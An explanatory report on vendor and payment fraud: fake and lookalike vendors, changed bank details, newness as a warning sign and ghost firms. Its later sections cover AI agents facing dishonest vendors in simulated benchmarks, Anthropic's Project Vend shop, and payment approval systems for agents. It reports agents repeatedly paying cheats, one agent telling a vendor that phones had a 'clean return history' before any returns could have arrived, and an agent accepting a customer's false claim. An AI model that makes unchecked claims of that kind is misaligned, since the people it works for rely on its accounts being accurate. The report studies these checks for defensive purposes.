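| Outsider's company with a real vendor's name | Passes, unless staff compare the country or number with the real vendor's | Passes | Caught, if staff call the real vendor |
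| Fraudster's account on a real vendor's record | Passes | Caught, unless the account name is similar | Caught |
| Dormant vendor revived with a new account | Passes, if the business still exists | Caught, unless the account name is similar | Caught, if the real business can still be reached |

In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations said they verified transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. Of those, 63% considered this very effective and another 31% effective. These ratings are treasury staff's opinions. The survey didn't measure how many frauds the calls stopped, and it can't show how often staff actually make them.

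### What an approval adds

Deloitte's *EGF Apparel* (2025) shows how much a company's call-back policy can differ from what its staff do. It is a teaching case about a US department store chain, so its numbers illustrate the problem but are not evidence of how common it is.

On July 1, EGF's accounts payable manager received an email asking how a vendor could change its bank account. It appeared to come from Jane Williams, EGF's usual contact at Shoe Designers, which made shoes for EGF's stores. The sender's domain had a hyphen between "Shoe" and "Designers" that the real domain lacked. The manager replied with the procedure, and the impostor returned a completed and signed form on July 20.

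The manager then filled in an internal change form and sent it to the assistant controller, who approved it on July 24. Two days later, the new account was in the vendor master file. During August, EGF received and paid genuine invoices for shoes it had bought. It learned of the fraud on September 2, when the real Shoe Designers asked about $3 million in outstanding invoices.

EGF had a policy that should have stopped this. For every change to a vendor's bank details, accounts payable had to find an invoice it had already paid, call the vendor using the contact details on that invoice, confirm the request, and attach the evidence to the form. The assistant controller had announced the policy the previous October.

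Internal auditors later examined all 110 bank changes from that financial year and found that only five forms contained the required information. The rest had no complete record that anyone had made the call. The assistant controller had mainly checked that the form included the bank account number, which could catch a blank field but not a fraudster's account number.

The chief security officer found no sign that either employee was involved in the fraud. The missing calls probably went unnoticed because most bank changes are legitimate. A reviewer who approves dozens of incomplete forms without trouble has little reason to question the next one. EGF paid about $58.2 million to the 110 vendors after their changes, and the case mentions only one fraud.

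EGF responded by adding three fields to the form: the phone number from the earlier invoice, the name of the person staff spoke to, and the date. This makes a missing call easier to notice, though someone could still fill in the fields without phoning. The reviewer could occasionally call again to check that the first call took place.

An approval therefore shows only that someone accepted the record. EGF could truthfully have reported in AFP's survey that it had a policy for verifying changes, as 96% of respondents did.

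### Checking again when details change

A vendor's registration and years of good deliveries are no evidence that a new bank account belongs to it. Before paying into the new account, the company should check who owns it, call the vendor and approve the change. If the vendor's legal name or tax number also changes, the company may be dealing with a different entity and should repeat the registration checks.

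Changes to contact details also matter, because call-backs depend on them. An impostor could first ask accounts payable to update the vendor's phone number, wait a few weeks, and then send a new bank account. Staff who call the number on record would reach the impostor. EGF's rule of taking the number from an invoice it had already paid gives some protection if the invoice predates the phone number change.

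A company can also notify the vendor of the change using its old contact details, and wait before the next payment. AFP recommends setting standard payment times, because a delay gives staff longer to spot a fraud. It also recommends looking closely at requests for immediate payment. At EGF, a delay alone might have needed to last more than a month to stop the fraud, since the real vendor did not ask about its money until 38 days after the change. A notice to the real Jane Williams could have exposed the fraud much sooner.

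A vendor may also get a new owner, stop trading, or start charging more than its competitors without anyone updating its record. The Journal of Accountancy recommends monitoring vendors' prices and performance, and assigning this to someone who doesn't manage the relationship. After Barlow's fraud, Queensland Health began requiring agreements that made grant recipients report what they had delivered before receiving further payments. Such reports come closer than any identity check to establishing whether the payee is supplying something.

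### Purchases that skip the checks

Full onboarding can cost more in staff time than a small purchase is worth, so companies often exempt some payments. One way is to put several payees under a shared record, like Richmond's "Miscellaneous Vendor" label. Staff enter the payee's details for each payment instead of creating a record for someone they expect to pay once. But a shared record makes it harder to notice that the same person keeps getting paid.

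Queensland Health had a similar weakness in its general purpose vouchers, which were meant for one-off spending. According to the Crime and Misconduct Commission, Barlow used them for his false invoices because they would attract much less scrutiny. They let him avoid payment methods that he considered "more or less impossible to defraud" because those methods involved five to seven people. HIC had its own vendor record, so the vouchers didn't exempt it from onboarding.

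The department could have limited the damage by counting payments to each payee and having someone other than Barlow do a new check when a second voucher came in. HIC's second payment came less than a month after its first, and a check at that point might have stopped the payments after A$33,000. Reviewing a unit's spending can also catch fraud. Another Queensland Health employee used 15 vouchers to pay his partner's business about A$139,000, and routine checks within his unit exposed him in about a year.

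Purchase cards are another common exemption. An employee can pay a merchant by card without anyone adding the merchant to the vendor file. The company relies instead on spending limits and on reviewing the card statement afterwards. The bank or payment processor that handles the merchant's card payments may have checked its identity, but Paul Welch still opened processor accounts under a lookalike name.

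Barlow also had a card with limits of A$1,000 a day and A$10,000 a month. If the department had enforced the monthly limit, he could have spent at most A$120,000 a year on it, less than the A$137,592.40 he took with each of 28 HIC payments. A limit like this caps the loss, though it doesn't make an unchecked merchant safer.

Both of his limits needed better enforcement. An internal audit found many card transactions above A$1,000 and larger payments that he had apparently split into several smaller ones. The auditors were also unsure whether the department had used one of the vendors. His voucher approval limit in his last job was A$10,000, and every voucher he signed under that job title exceeded it. A company that exempts small purchases therefore needs a system that blocks payments over the limit and totals what each merchant receives across all cards and employees.

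## How strongly does a vendor's newness point to fraud?

Companies do most of their checking when they add a vendor, so they treat an unfamiliar vendor as a bigger risk than one they already pay. This is partly reasonable, since an invented vendor has to be added to the vendor file at some point. But most new vendors are honest, and some frauds use a vendor the company has paid for years. How useful newness is as a warning sign depends on what "new" means and how many honest vendors are also new.

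### Three meanings of "new"

A vendor is new to the buyer if the buyer has never paid it, and recently founded if the business hasn't existed for long. Any vendor can also have new payment details, usually a bank account that the buyer hasn't paid into before.

A vendor can be a new business, new to the buyer, or paid through a new bank account. A hundred-year-old steelmaker is still new to a factory that orders from it for the first time. Barlow's trading name, HIC, was new in all three senses when he set it up as a payee at Queensland Health. In the Weld County fraud, only the bank account was new.

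A company used for fraud can also stop being new before the fraud ends. If the reported dates of the thefts are right, the Latvian company that Rimasauskas used was less than five months old when Google paid it and at least 16 months old when Facebook did. A warning about companies under a year old would have covered the Google theft but missed the Facebook theft, which was much larger.

The buyer needs different records to notice each kind of newness. Its own payment history shows whether it has paid the vendor before, but only a company register or a similar outside source shows when the vendor was founded. To notice a new bank account, the buyer has to compare the vendor's current record with an earlier version.

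### How a system decides whether it knows a payee

A system that flags new payees has to compare some attribute, such as a name, tax number, bank account or web domain, with existing records. If this attribute, called the identity key, matches a record, the system treats the payee as known, even if everything else about the payee has changed.

The table shows how four keys would treat two of the frauds described earlier, and which honest vendors they would wrongly flag.

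| Identity key | Lookalike company with its own bank account | Real vendor with a fraudster's bank account | Honest vendor that would look new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor name | Known, if the name is the same | Known | One that changes its name |
| Tax or registration number | New, unless the fraudster gives the real vendor's number | Known | One that moves its business to a new legal entity |
| Bank account | New | New | One that changes banks |
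| Web domain of the sender | New, unless the fraudster controls a real mailbox | New, unless the fraudster controls a real mailbox | One that moves to a new domain |

A name is the weakest of these keys against a lookalike vendor, because a fraudster can choose a name to match. If the system requires an exact match, it will treat "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" as different vendors and raise many false alarms. If it accepts similar names, a lookalike such as Cappo, LLC may pass as the vendor it imitates. Auditors also search for similar names, but they investigate near matches rather than accept them.

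Software can check web domains better than people can. The fake Wildcat Contractors domain looked right in an email, but a character-by-character comparison with the real one would have caught it.

Checking a payee's name, tax number and bank account together gives more information than checking any one of them. A payee for whom all three are unfamiliar is probably an ordinary new vendor. A payee with a familiar name but an unfamiliar tax number may be a lookalike, or a real vendor that has reorganised, so staff should call the vendor they know before paying. They should do the same when the name and tax number are familiar but the bank account is not.

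A buyer can also identify vendors by their owners. Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla (2023), in *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*, studied shell companies that won public contracts in the Mexican states of Puebla and Guanajuato. They linked any two companies that had a shareholder, administrator or other officer in common. The largest group in Guanajuato had nine companies. A buyer that identified vendors by tax number would have counted these as nine unrelated vendors, and could have treated the ninth as new after paying the other eight.

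This key has limits too, because a fraudster can avoid the comparison by putting a different person's name on each company. In both states, shell companies with no recorded link to another took more money overall than those in groups.

### An invented example with 5,000 vendors

Suppose a company has 5,000 vendors and added 500 of them in the past year. Two of the new vendors and one of the other 4,500 are fraudulent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

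| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vendors | 2 | 498 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Other vendors | 1 | 4,499 | 4,500 | 0.022% |

A new vendor is 18 times as likely to be fraudulent as one of the others:

(2 ÷ 500) ÷ (1 ÷ 4,500) = 18

Yet a new vendor, though 18 times as likely to be fraudulent as an older one, still has only a 1 in 250 chance of being so. If the company reviews all 500 new vendors, 498 of them will be honest. It will also miss one of the three frauds, because that one is an older vendor.

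Newness is more useful in combination with other signs. For example, a mismatch between the vendor's name and the name on its bank account deserves much more attention when the vendor is new. Suppose this mismatch occurs for half of fraudulent vendors and 2% of honest ones, whether they are new or not. Among the 500 new vendors, the company would expect mismatches for one fraudulent vendor and about ten honest ones, so roughly one mismatch in 11 would involve fraud. Among the other 4,500, it would expect mismatches for an average of 0.5 fraudulent vendors and about 90 honest ones, so roughly one mismatch in 180 would involve fraud.

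The result also depends on how many vendors the company adds. In the next table, only the number of new vendors changes, and there are still two frauds among them and one among the rest.

| New vendors out of 5,000 | Fraud rate among new vendors | Fraud rate among the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.020% | 98 |
| 500 | 0.4% | 0.022% | 18 |
| 1,500 | 0.13% | 0.029% | 4.7 |

A company that rarely adds vendors would learn more from newness than one that adds them all the time.

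Real fraud rates can be much lower than the ones in this example. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that payment fraud in the European Economic Area was about 0.002% of transaction value in 2024, or €1 in every €50,000. Suppose payments to new payees made up 10% of that value and were 18 times as likely per euro to be fraudulent as other payments. Fraudsters would then get about €1 of every €7,500 sent to new payees. The official rate covers all sorts of payers and payments and probably misses most invented vendors.

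### Why the first payment still matters

Every fictitious vendor is new when it receives its first payment. The median billing scheme in the ACFE's survey lasted 14 months. If a fictitious vendor bills monthly for that long, 13 of its 14 payments go to a vendor already on file. If the bills are all the same size, those 13 payments account for about 93% of the loss.

A review before the first payment can therefore prevent the whole loss, but only if the reviewer recognises the fraud. If the vendor passes, a system that flags only new vendors won't flag it again. The first payment to HIC was A$33,000, about 0.2% of what it eventually received.

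This also affects how strong a sign newness appears to be in data. Suppose that fake vendors bill monthly for 14 months and honest ones bill monthly for 60, and that both kinds join the file at a steady rate. A researcher could measure newness in two ways:

- By payment. One in 14 payments to fake vendors is a first payment, compared with one in 60 payments to honest vendors. A first payment is then about 4.5 times as likely to be fraudulent as a later one.
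- By vendor. At any given time, 12 in every 14 fake vendors joined the file within the past year, compared with 12 in every 60 honest ones. A vendor added in the past year is then 24 times as likely to be fake as an older one.

Both results are based on the same frauds. The ratio by vendor is higher partly because a vendor counts as new for a whole year in that ratio, but only once in the ratio by payment. A study of payments can therefore make newness look like a weak sign of fraud even if every fake vendor was added to the file recently.

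### Company age in public procurement

Researchers have tested company age as a warning sign in government contracts, where contract and company records are often public. *Proxy indicators for the corrupt misuse of corporations*, a briefing from the anti-corruption research centre U4, uses contracts in Hungary and Sweden from 2009 to 2014 to compare older companies with those that were less than a year old when they started dealing with the state.

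The researchers had no list of proven frauds, so they looked at two indirect signs of corruption. Young companies were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be the only bidder in a tender that was supposed to be competitive. Their profit rates were also 1 to 3 percentage points higher, which the researchers treated as a sign of corruption because a company with a corrupt contract can overcharge.

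These gaps are small and have innocent explanations. A start-up with a new product, for example, may have high margins and no competitors. The one-year limit was also chosen for simplicity, and U4 recommends statistical tests to adapt it to each country. Data on contract values and company finances covered only some of the contracts. The study shows that young companies differ slightly from older ones on two measures, but not how many of them were corrupt.

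Young companies received a much larger share of procurement spending in Hungary than in Sweden, which fits Hungary's reputation for more corruption. Their share in Hungary fell after the government changed in 2010. The researchers doubt that corruption had declined and think companies set up for corrupt purposes had probably just turned a year old, so they no longer counted as young. If so, an age limit works best just after fraudsters set up their companies and becomes less effective as those companies age.

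The Mexican shell companies were often too old for such a limit to catch. In Puebla, 90 of them received $26 million from 53 public bodies between 2015 and 2018. In Guanajuato, 138 received $23 million from 33 public bodies between 2014 and 2019. In both states, more than half of the companies existed before the contracting period began, and those companies received more than half of the money. Some of the companies with no links to others dated from the 1990s.

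However, a company founded in late 2014 and paid in early 2015 would count as older in this comparison, so many of the "older" companies may still have been young when they won their first contract. The most common founding date for the unlinked companies was just one year before the period began. The journalists and officials who collected the cases were looking for wrongdoing rather than drawing a representative sample, and Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla warn that this may explain the peaks in founding dates. The data also include no comparison group of honest vendors, so they can show that some shell companies are old, but not whether shell companies are younger on average than other companies.

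### Ghost firms in Ecuador's tax records

The best evidence on confirmed fake sellers comes from tax fraud. A ghost firm issues false receipts so that its clients can claim tax deductions for things they never bought. The client normally knows the receipts are false, whereas a company cheated by an employee using a fake vendor does not. In *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023) combined Ecuador's records of transactions between firms with a list of 811 ghost firms that the tax authority had identified.

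The authority first used audits, whistle-blowers and tax records to look for suspicious firms. Many of these firms had filed no returns, or reported very little income, although other firms claimed to have bought a lot from them. Officials then tried to reach each firm at its registered address and by email. They published the names of those they couldn't reach and gave those firms a chance to prove they existed. About 7% of the candidates dropped off the list during this process.

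In 2015, about 5% of the firms in the data claimed deductions for purchases from at least one of these ghosts. On average, the ghosts accounted for 14% of those firms' purchases by value. Most of those firms used only one ghost that year.

Purchases from ghosts differed from the same clients' other purchases in several ways:

- The number of ghost purchases in December was more than twice the monthly average for January to June, while the number of other purchases was only about 6% higher. Firms probably waited until they knew how much profit they wanted to hide.
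- 6.5% of ghost purchases were for multiples of $500 before tax, compared with 0.7% of other purchases.
- Ghost purchases clustered just below $5,000 including tax. Above that amount, firms had to pay through a bank or card, which would have left a record.

SJR Enterprises also billed just under $5,000, but to get past an approver, not to avoid a bank record.

The tax authority hadn't used these patterns to choose the 811 firms, so the comparison isn't circular. The difference in round amounts is about nine to one, but a round amount still doesn't prove that the vendor is a ghost. On average, ghosts supplied 3.6% of their clients' purchases by number between 2010 and 2015. If that was the overall share, only about a quarter of the clients' purchases for multiples of $500 came from a ghost. The proportion would be much lower among all firms, because these clients had all used a ghost.

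These differences concern the transactions, not the seller's age. Some indirect evidence suggests that ghosts don't last long. Ghosts accounted for an average of 14.1% of their clients' purchases by value in 2015, compared with 10.4% over 2010 to 2015, and Carrillo and colleagues suggest that earlier ghosts may have disappeared before the authority made its list. They also say that ghosts often close down and reappear as new entities. A reopened ghost would not appear on a list of known offenders indexed by tax number.

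The tax authority responded by pursuing the clients, which couldn't disappear so easily. It notified 1,589 companies that it had detected ghost purchases in their returns. Those that amended their returns within 90 days reported an extra $20.6 million in tax.

The list may also be unrepresentative of ghosts in general, because the detection method could have missed any that answered their email. A call-back could likewise miss a fake vendor if an employee's accomplice answered the phone.

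### First purchases in card-fraud data

Card payments provide far more data than vendor files, but the fraud is usually different. Someone steals a card and uses it at a shop that may be honest. A purchase is suspicious if the cardholder doesn't normally buy from that shop.

In *APATE*, Van Vlasselaer, Bravo and colleagues (2015) studied about 3.3 million online payments made over five weeks with cards from a large Belgian issuer. For each payment, they recorded whether the cardholder had used the same merchant in the previous hour, day and week. Their models estimated the risk of fraud from this and other information, such as the amount and the time since the last purchase.

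The best model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It caught 87.4% of the frauds in a later week of data while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. The share of its alarms that would be real frauds depends on how common fraud is, and the study's figures for this conflict. One table lists a fraud rate of 0.78%, but the 48,000 frauds reported in the text would be nearly 1.5% of 3.3 million payments. About 41% of the model's alarms would be real frauds at the lower rate, and about 56% at the higher one.

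First purchases contributed little to this result. The model's two most important variables were the average amount spent at the merchant and the merchant's links to earlier fraud. In a simpler statistical model, a first purchase from the merchant in a week was associated with higher odds of fraud, but a first purchase in an hour was associated with lower odds. A likely explanation for the lower odds is that thieves often use a stolen card several times in quick succession, which can make a repeat purchase within the hour more suspicious than a first one.

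Newness may still be informative despite this result. The models also had the number of earlier purchases from the merchant and the time since the last one, which contain much of the same information. And the data covered too little history to distinguish a merchant the cardholder had never used from one they used every month.

Their risk scores started from known frauds and spread to connected cards and merchants. A merchant with no earlier payments in the data got a score of zero, the same as one with no links to fraud. A system that relies on past fraud in this way can rate a newly opened fake shop as low-risk until somebody reports it.

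New buyer accounts also show high relative risk but low absolute risk. In Visa's (2023) data, "new account fraud" was the most common type of fraud, with 525,000 transactions, or 39% of the total. It also had the highest fraud rate, but that rate was only 0.19%. Because these were buyers' accounts, the figures don't directly measure fraud by new sellers.

Known payees are not always safe either. European banks normally require two forms of proof from a customer making an electronic payment, but can skip this for payees the customer has marked as trusted. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) cites official figures showing that, among payments made without this step, fraud rates were extremely low for secure corporate payment systems but higher for some payments to trusted payees. The lighter checks may explain part of the difference.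 A fraudster who gets onto the trusted list, or persuades the customer to add them, faces lighter checks on every later payment.

### How often is the payee new?

How often online shoppers buy from a new merchant depends heavily on how much purchase history is checked. In the Belgian card data, 80% of payments went to a merchant where the cardholder had bought nothing in the previous week. This share is high largely because, for 52% of payments, the cardholder had made no online purchases at all in that week, so any merchant would have counted as new. Among the remaining payments, about 58% went to a merchant the cardholder hadn't used in that week. The share going to merchants the cardholder had never used must be lower than 80%, but five weeks of data can't show how much lower.

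A sign that appears in 80% of payments can't narrow down the search much. Even if every fraud were among those payments, the fraud rate there would be only 1.25 times the overall rate:

1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25

If only 10% of payments went to new payees, the fraud rate among those payments could, by the same calculation, be up to ten times the overall rate. A system that remembers past purchases for longer treats fewer regular payees as new, which makes newness a more useful sign of fraud.

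Companies rarely publish how many vendors they add each year, but Tulsa's tens of thousands of inactive vendors give some idea of how additions accumulate. A count of new vendors can also be a poor guide to spending, because a company may add many small vendors while most of its money goes to a few established ones.

Adding vendors can also lower a company's costs, a benefit that a fraud calculation leaves out. *Consumer Surplus from Suppliers* (Baqaee, Burstein and colleagues, 2023) used Belgian data to estimate how gaining or losing suppliers changes a company's costs. The cost of producing an extra unit fell by roughly 0.3% for every 1% of suppliers gained and rose by about the same amount for every 1% lost. In the version published in 2025, Baqaee and colleagues conclude that changes in suppliers plausibly account for about half of aggregate productivity growth. A company that avoided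 new vendors to prevent fraud could therefore face higher costs, even if it never recorded them as a loss.

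## How do AI agents fare with dishonest vendors?

The fraud figures so far come from purchases by people and companies. Developers have also let AI agents choose vendors, mostly in simulated businesses, some of which include dishonest vendors. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models by having each run an online retail business for a simulated year, five times. The models could buy stock from 576 vendors, 152 of them dishonest.

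Most of these dishonest vendors supply real goods but overcharge, deliver too little or send defective stock. They are more like bad merchants than like SJR Enterprises, which supplied nothing. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

### Five ways to cheat

The agent started each run with ¥100,000 and could open up to four online stores. It had to find vendors, agree on prices with them by chat, and sell what it bought. Its instructions warned that not all vendors were honest. A vendor search returned names, contact details and product categories, but no ratings. Every category had seven or eight honest vendors and two or three dishonest ones.

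Fixed rules set the vendors' prices, and a language model only put them into words, so even a persuasive agent couldn't talk a vendor below its lowest price. The agent paid in full as soon as it agreed to a deal, before the goods arrived, so it couldn't refuse to pay for drums that never came, as a company that uses a three-way match can.

The table lists the five scams and how many negotiations the agents completed with vendors running each one. Nearly all of these negotiations ended in a deal.

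| Scam | Vendors | What the vendor does | When the agent could notice | Concluded negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | Refuses orders until the agent pays ¥1,000 for member prices that never arrive | During the negotiation | 14 |
| Promised discount | 31 | Offers a very low price on the next order, then doesn't honour it | During the negotiation, or at the next order | 309 |
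| False urgency | 30 | Invents deadlines, rival buyers or a last batch | During the negotiation | 133 |
| Short delivery | 30 | Delivers 60% to 70% of the quantity paid for | When the goods arrive | 263 |
| Defective stock | 30 | Sends goods that customers return at least 40% of the time | Days after the agent ships them to customers | 444 |

The first three types also have a higher minimum price than an honest vendor. For one health supplement with a market price of ¥199.75, honest vendors and cheats both start at about ¥150. An honest vendor will go down to ¥101.27, but one of these cheats won't go below ¥110.26. Across all product categories, their minimum price is on average about 22% higher than an honest vendor's.

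An agent that haggles can notice this. With each counter-offer, honest vendors lowered their price by an average of 3.9% to 9.9% of the market price, depending on their bargaining style, while these cheats lowered theirs by only 0.8% to 1.7%. The vendors that delivered short or defective goods lowered theirs by about 4.4%, which is within the honest range. They had instructions to quote fairly and never hint at the problem, so neither their prices nor their messages revealed it.

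Even a visible scam could work. The agents paid a membership fee only three times across 90 runs, but they concluded more negotiations with vendors that promised a future discount than with vendors that delivered less than agreed.

### How much money reached the cheats

The share of order spending that went to cheats ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The median across the 18 models was about 9.4%. Cheats made up 26% of the vendor list, so every model did better than it would have by spreading its money evenly. These five models show how much the results differed:

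| Model | Share of order spending | Amount paid to cheats per run | Cheats bought from per run | Orders with cheats per run | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥400 | 0.2 | 0.2 | ¥259,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥49,700 | 0.8 | 3.0 | ¥805,000 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.85% | ¥67,400 | 0.2 | 8.8 | ¥165,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥689,100 | 5.2 | 44.2 | ¥1,431,000 |
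| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥13,100 | 1.2 | 4.2 | ¥1,100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made more money than any other model, even though it also paid the most to dishonest vendors. The table shows what the agents paid these vendors, not what they lost. An overcharging vendor still delivers goods, and a short delivery still contains most of the order, so an agent that sells enough can profit from both.

The models approached cheats at similar rates, roughly in line with the cheats' share of the vendor list, but differed in how often they then bought from them. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered from 4.0% of the cheats it approached, the lowest share, and GPT-5.6 Sol ordered from 31.7%, the highest. This doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4.7 was better at recognising fraud, because the records don't show whether an agent judged a vendor and refused or simply stopped writing.

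The lower figure also depends on very little data. The published averages imply that Claude Opus 4.7 approached about 25 cheats over its five runs and placed a single order with one of them, for about ¥2,000. An order with a second cheat would have doubled its rate. For 15 of the 18 models, the spending share's standard deviation across runs was larger than its average, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

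Hard bargaining may have helped agents avoid cheats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5 never accepted an honest vendor's opening quote, and they had the lowest, third-lowest and fourth-lowest shares of spending on cheats. A hard bargainer has more chances to notice a vendor that won't lower its price, but it may also give up on more negotiations.

The vendors' email addresses accidentally revealed which vendors were cheats, because each address ended in an identification number and the honest vendors had the lower numbers in every category. An agent that noticed this could have avoided all 152 cheats without sending a message. All of the models kept contacting cheats, so it seems none of them used this pattern.

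### Buying from the same cheat again

The agents made 1,141 agreements with cheats, and 943 of these involved an item that the agent bought from the same cheat at least twice in that run. The 943 include the first purchase of each item as well as the repeat purchases.

Going by the published averages, the agents bought from 138 cheats, counting a vendor once for each run in which it made a sale. They made about eight agreements with each, on average. At most 138 of the agreements could have been the first with a vendor, so at least 1,003, or 88%, were not, though some of those may have been for other items in the same first order.

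Qwen3.7-Max and Claude Opus 4.7 each bought from only one dishonest vendor in five runs. Claude Opus 4.7 bought from its vendor once. Qwen3.7-Max placed 44 orders with its vendor, counting each item separately, and paid it about ¥337,000, nearly half of its order spending in that run. Repeat orders accounted for almost all of the difference in what the two models paid dishonest vendors.

Part of the problem may be that the agents lost track of their own history. The test software deletes an agent's oldest messages when the conversation gets too long, and no tool shows how often the agent has bought from a vendor. Agents could keep up to 20 notes outside the conversation, but only 2.1% of their tool calls involved these notes. An accounts payable department, by contrast, has payment records that don't depend on anyone's memory.

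The agents didn't get better at avoiding cheats as the year went on. For 17 of the 18 models, deals with cheats made up a larger share of concluded negotiations in the second half of the run than in the first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average increase was 15 percentage points. But for 15 of those 17 models, the change varied so much between runs that its standard deviation exceeded its average. The share may have risen because vendors in the simulation close after 10 to 20 completed orders, so agents may have had to replace honest vendors they relied on. Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

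### What a reviewer could have noticed

Fan and colleagues didn't test human review, so we have to infer its likely effect from how the scams work. A person who looked at each vendor before the agent's first order might have recognised a membership fee, an implausible discount or a made-up deadline from the chat alone. But 707 of the 1,163 concluded negotiations with cheats, or 61%, were with vendors whose scam only became apparent after delivery. A reviewer who saw only the chat and the price would have had no reason to reject them.

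A real reviewer might have more evidence, such as complaints from other customers, which the simulation doesn't provide. Companies' onboarding checks would probably add little, since a real business that sends defective goods can pass them all.

Before a second order, the reviewer could also check whether the first had arrived in full. In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from a vendor called Vertex Supply, and 103 arrived six days later. The missing 47 packs had cost ¥5,264. The arrival notice gave the delivered quantity but not the ordered one, and the agent never compared them. Software could compare the two quantities and ask a person to look only when they differ.

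Defective goods take longer to detect. GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones from Crystal Direct in July. When it checked for returns on August 6, it had sold four and none had come back. It told the vendor that the phones had a "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at a slightly higher price. But returns in the simulation arrive three to seven days after shipping, and the four phones were still within that period. Ten days later, customers were returning half the phones sold from the July delivery.

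Waiting a week would have helped, although four sales are a small sample. If each defective phone has a 40% chance of coming back, the chance that none of the four does is:

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

With ten sales, it falls to about 0.6%. A high return rate doesn't prove cheating either, since customers in the simulation return about half of some women's clothing even when nothing is wrong with it. The reviewer would need to know the product's normal return rate.

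If a check had stopped every cheat after its first agreement, at most 138 of the 1,141 agreements would have gone ahead. No real check would be that good. The simulation may also overstate the value of checking at the second order, because its cheats use the same scam from their first order onwards. A real fraudster could fill a small first order properly, pass the check, and cheat on a larger one later.

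The simulation differs from real purchasing in other ways, so its numbers shouldn't be applied directly to real purchases. More than a quarter of the vendors are cheats, far more than most buyers would meet. Every vendor is also unfamiliar at the start of the year, and none changes from honest to dishonest, so the results can't show how risky a new vendor is compared with one the buyer has used for years. The simulation has no employees inventing vendors and no impostors changing bank details. As in ordinary online shopping, though, the agent pays before the goods arrive.

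### Simulated and real vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench 2, another simulation with dishonest vendors. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock and negotiating with vendors, some of them adversarial. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model's headline score is an average over five runs.

That score measures how well a model runs the whole business, so it doesn't show how much money went to dishonest vendors. A model could score well and still buy from many of them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in E-Commerce Bench. In Vending-Bench 2, language models also play the vendors and set their prices. Fan and colleagues criticise this because the vendors' behaviour varies from run to run and agents may be able to manipulate them. However, real vendors can also be persuaded.

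Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions seven, in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. The agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which vendors to use. Andon Labs may help with ordering on request, for a fee.

The AI company Anthropic worked with Andon Labs on one such shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper was a version of the Claude model that staff called Claudius. In the first phase, Anthropic found that Claudius was good at using web searches to find vendors for unusual items employees requested. But it lost money, and employees talked it into selling things at a loss.

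Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering an employee's request for a new product. Previously, it had tended to promise a low price and quick delivery. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares this procedure to the checklists that help human employees avoid common mistakes.

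The procedure covered prices and delivery times, and Anthropic doesn't describe a similar one for checking whether a vendor was genuine. The result supports the general idea that an agent does better when it has to look something up before committing, but it isn't evidence about vendor checks.

Claudius also had to ask a person before every purchase, even from a vendor it had used before, because it could compare vendors online but couldn't pay them. Anthropic doesn't report how often that person refused, or whether any vendor turned out to be dishonest. The arrangement was workable for a small office shop, but an agent that places hundreds of orders a year would need much more of someone's time.

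A second AI agent was less useful as a check. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

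Anthropic attributes the agents' shared blind spots to their use of the same model. Two human reviewers who read the same forged file would have a similar problem. An agent reviewing another agent's vendor might do better if it ran on a different model or, as in a call-back, used information that the first agent didn't supply. Anthropic tested neither arrangement.

The people who tried to trick Claudius were its customers, mostly Anthropic employees doing it for fun, rather than vendors. One claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new manager, and Claudius believed it without evidence. An agent that accepts a customer's claim so readily might also accept a vendor's claim about its stock or new bank account, but Project Vend didn't test this.

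## Should a new merchant pause an AI agent's purchase?

Claudius had to ask a person before every purchase. A new-merchant rule would require fewer reviews, because the agent would stop only before its first purchase from each merchant. Companies already review new vendors in a similar way, but shopping differs from company purchasing in ways that change both the risk and the value of a review.

### What agent payment systems do now

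Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, has customers approve everything an agent buys. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent sends a "spend request" with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase, and the customer has 30 minutes to approve it. Link then gives the agent a payment credential that works once, such as a temporary card number, so the agent never gets the customer's real one. If shipping or tax raises the price, the agent has to ask again before it can spend more.

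Customers approve with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan, which is meant to stop an agent from approving its own request. Link tells them they are approving only the amount. If the agent then buys a different product by mistake, the customer is responsible. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the wallet's launch announcement, Hill writes that Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can buy without asking.

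Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for recording what a person has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In one, the user sees the finished order and approves it. In the other, the user approves limits, and the agent can later sign for an order within them. In a worked example, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from "Demo Merchant" for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199. The permission expires after an hour.

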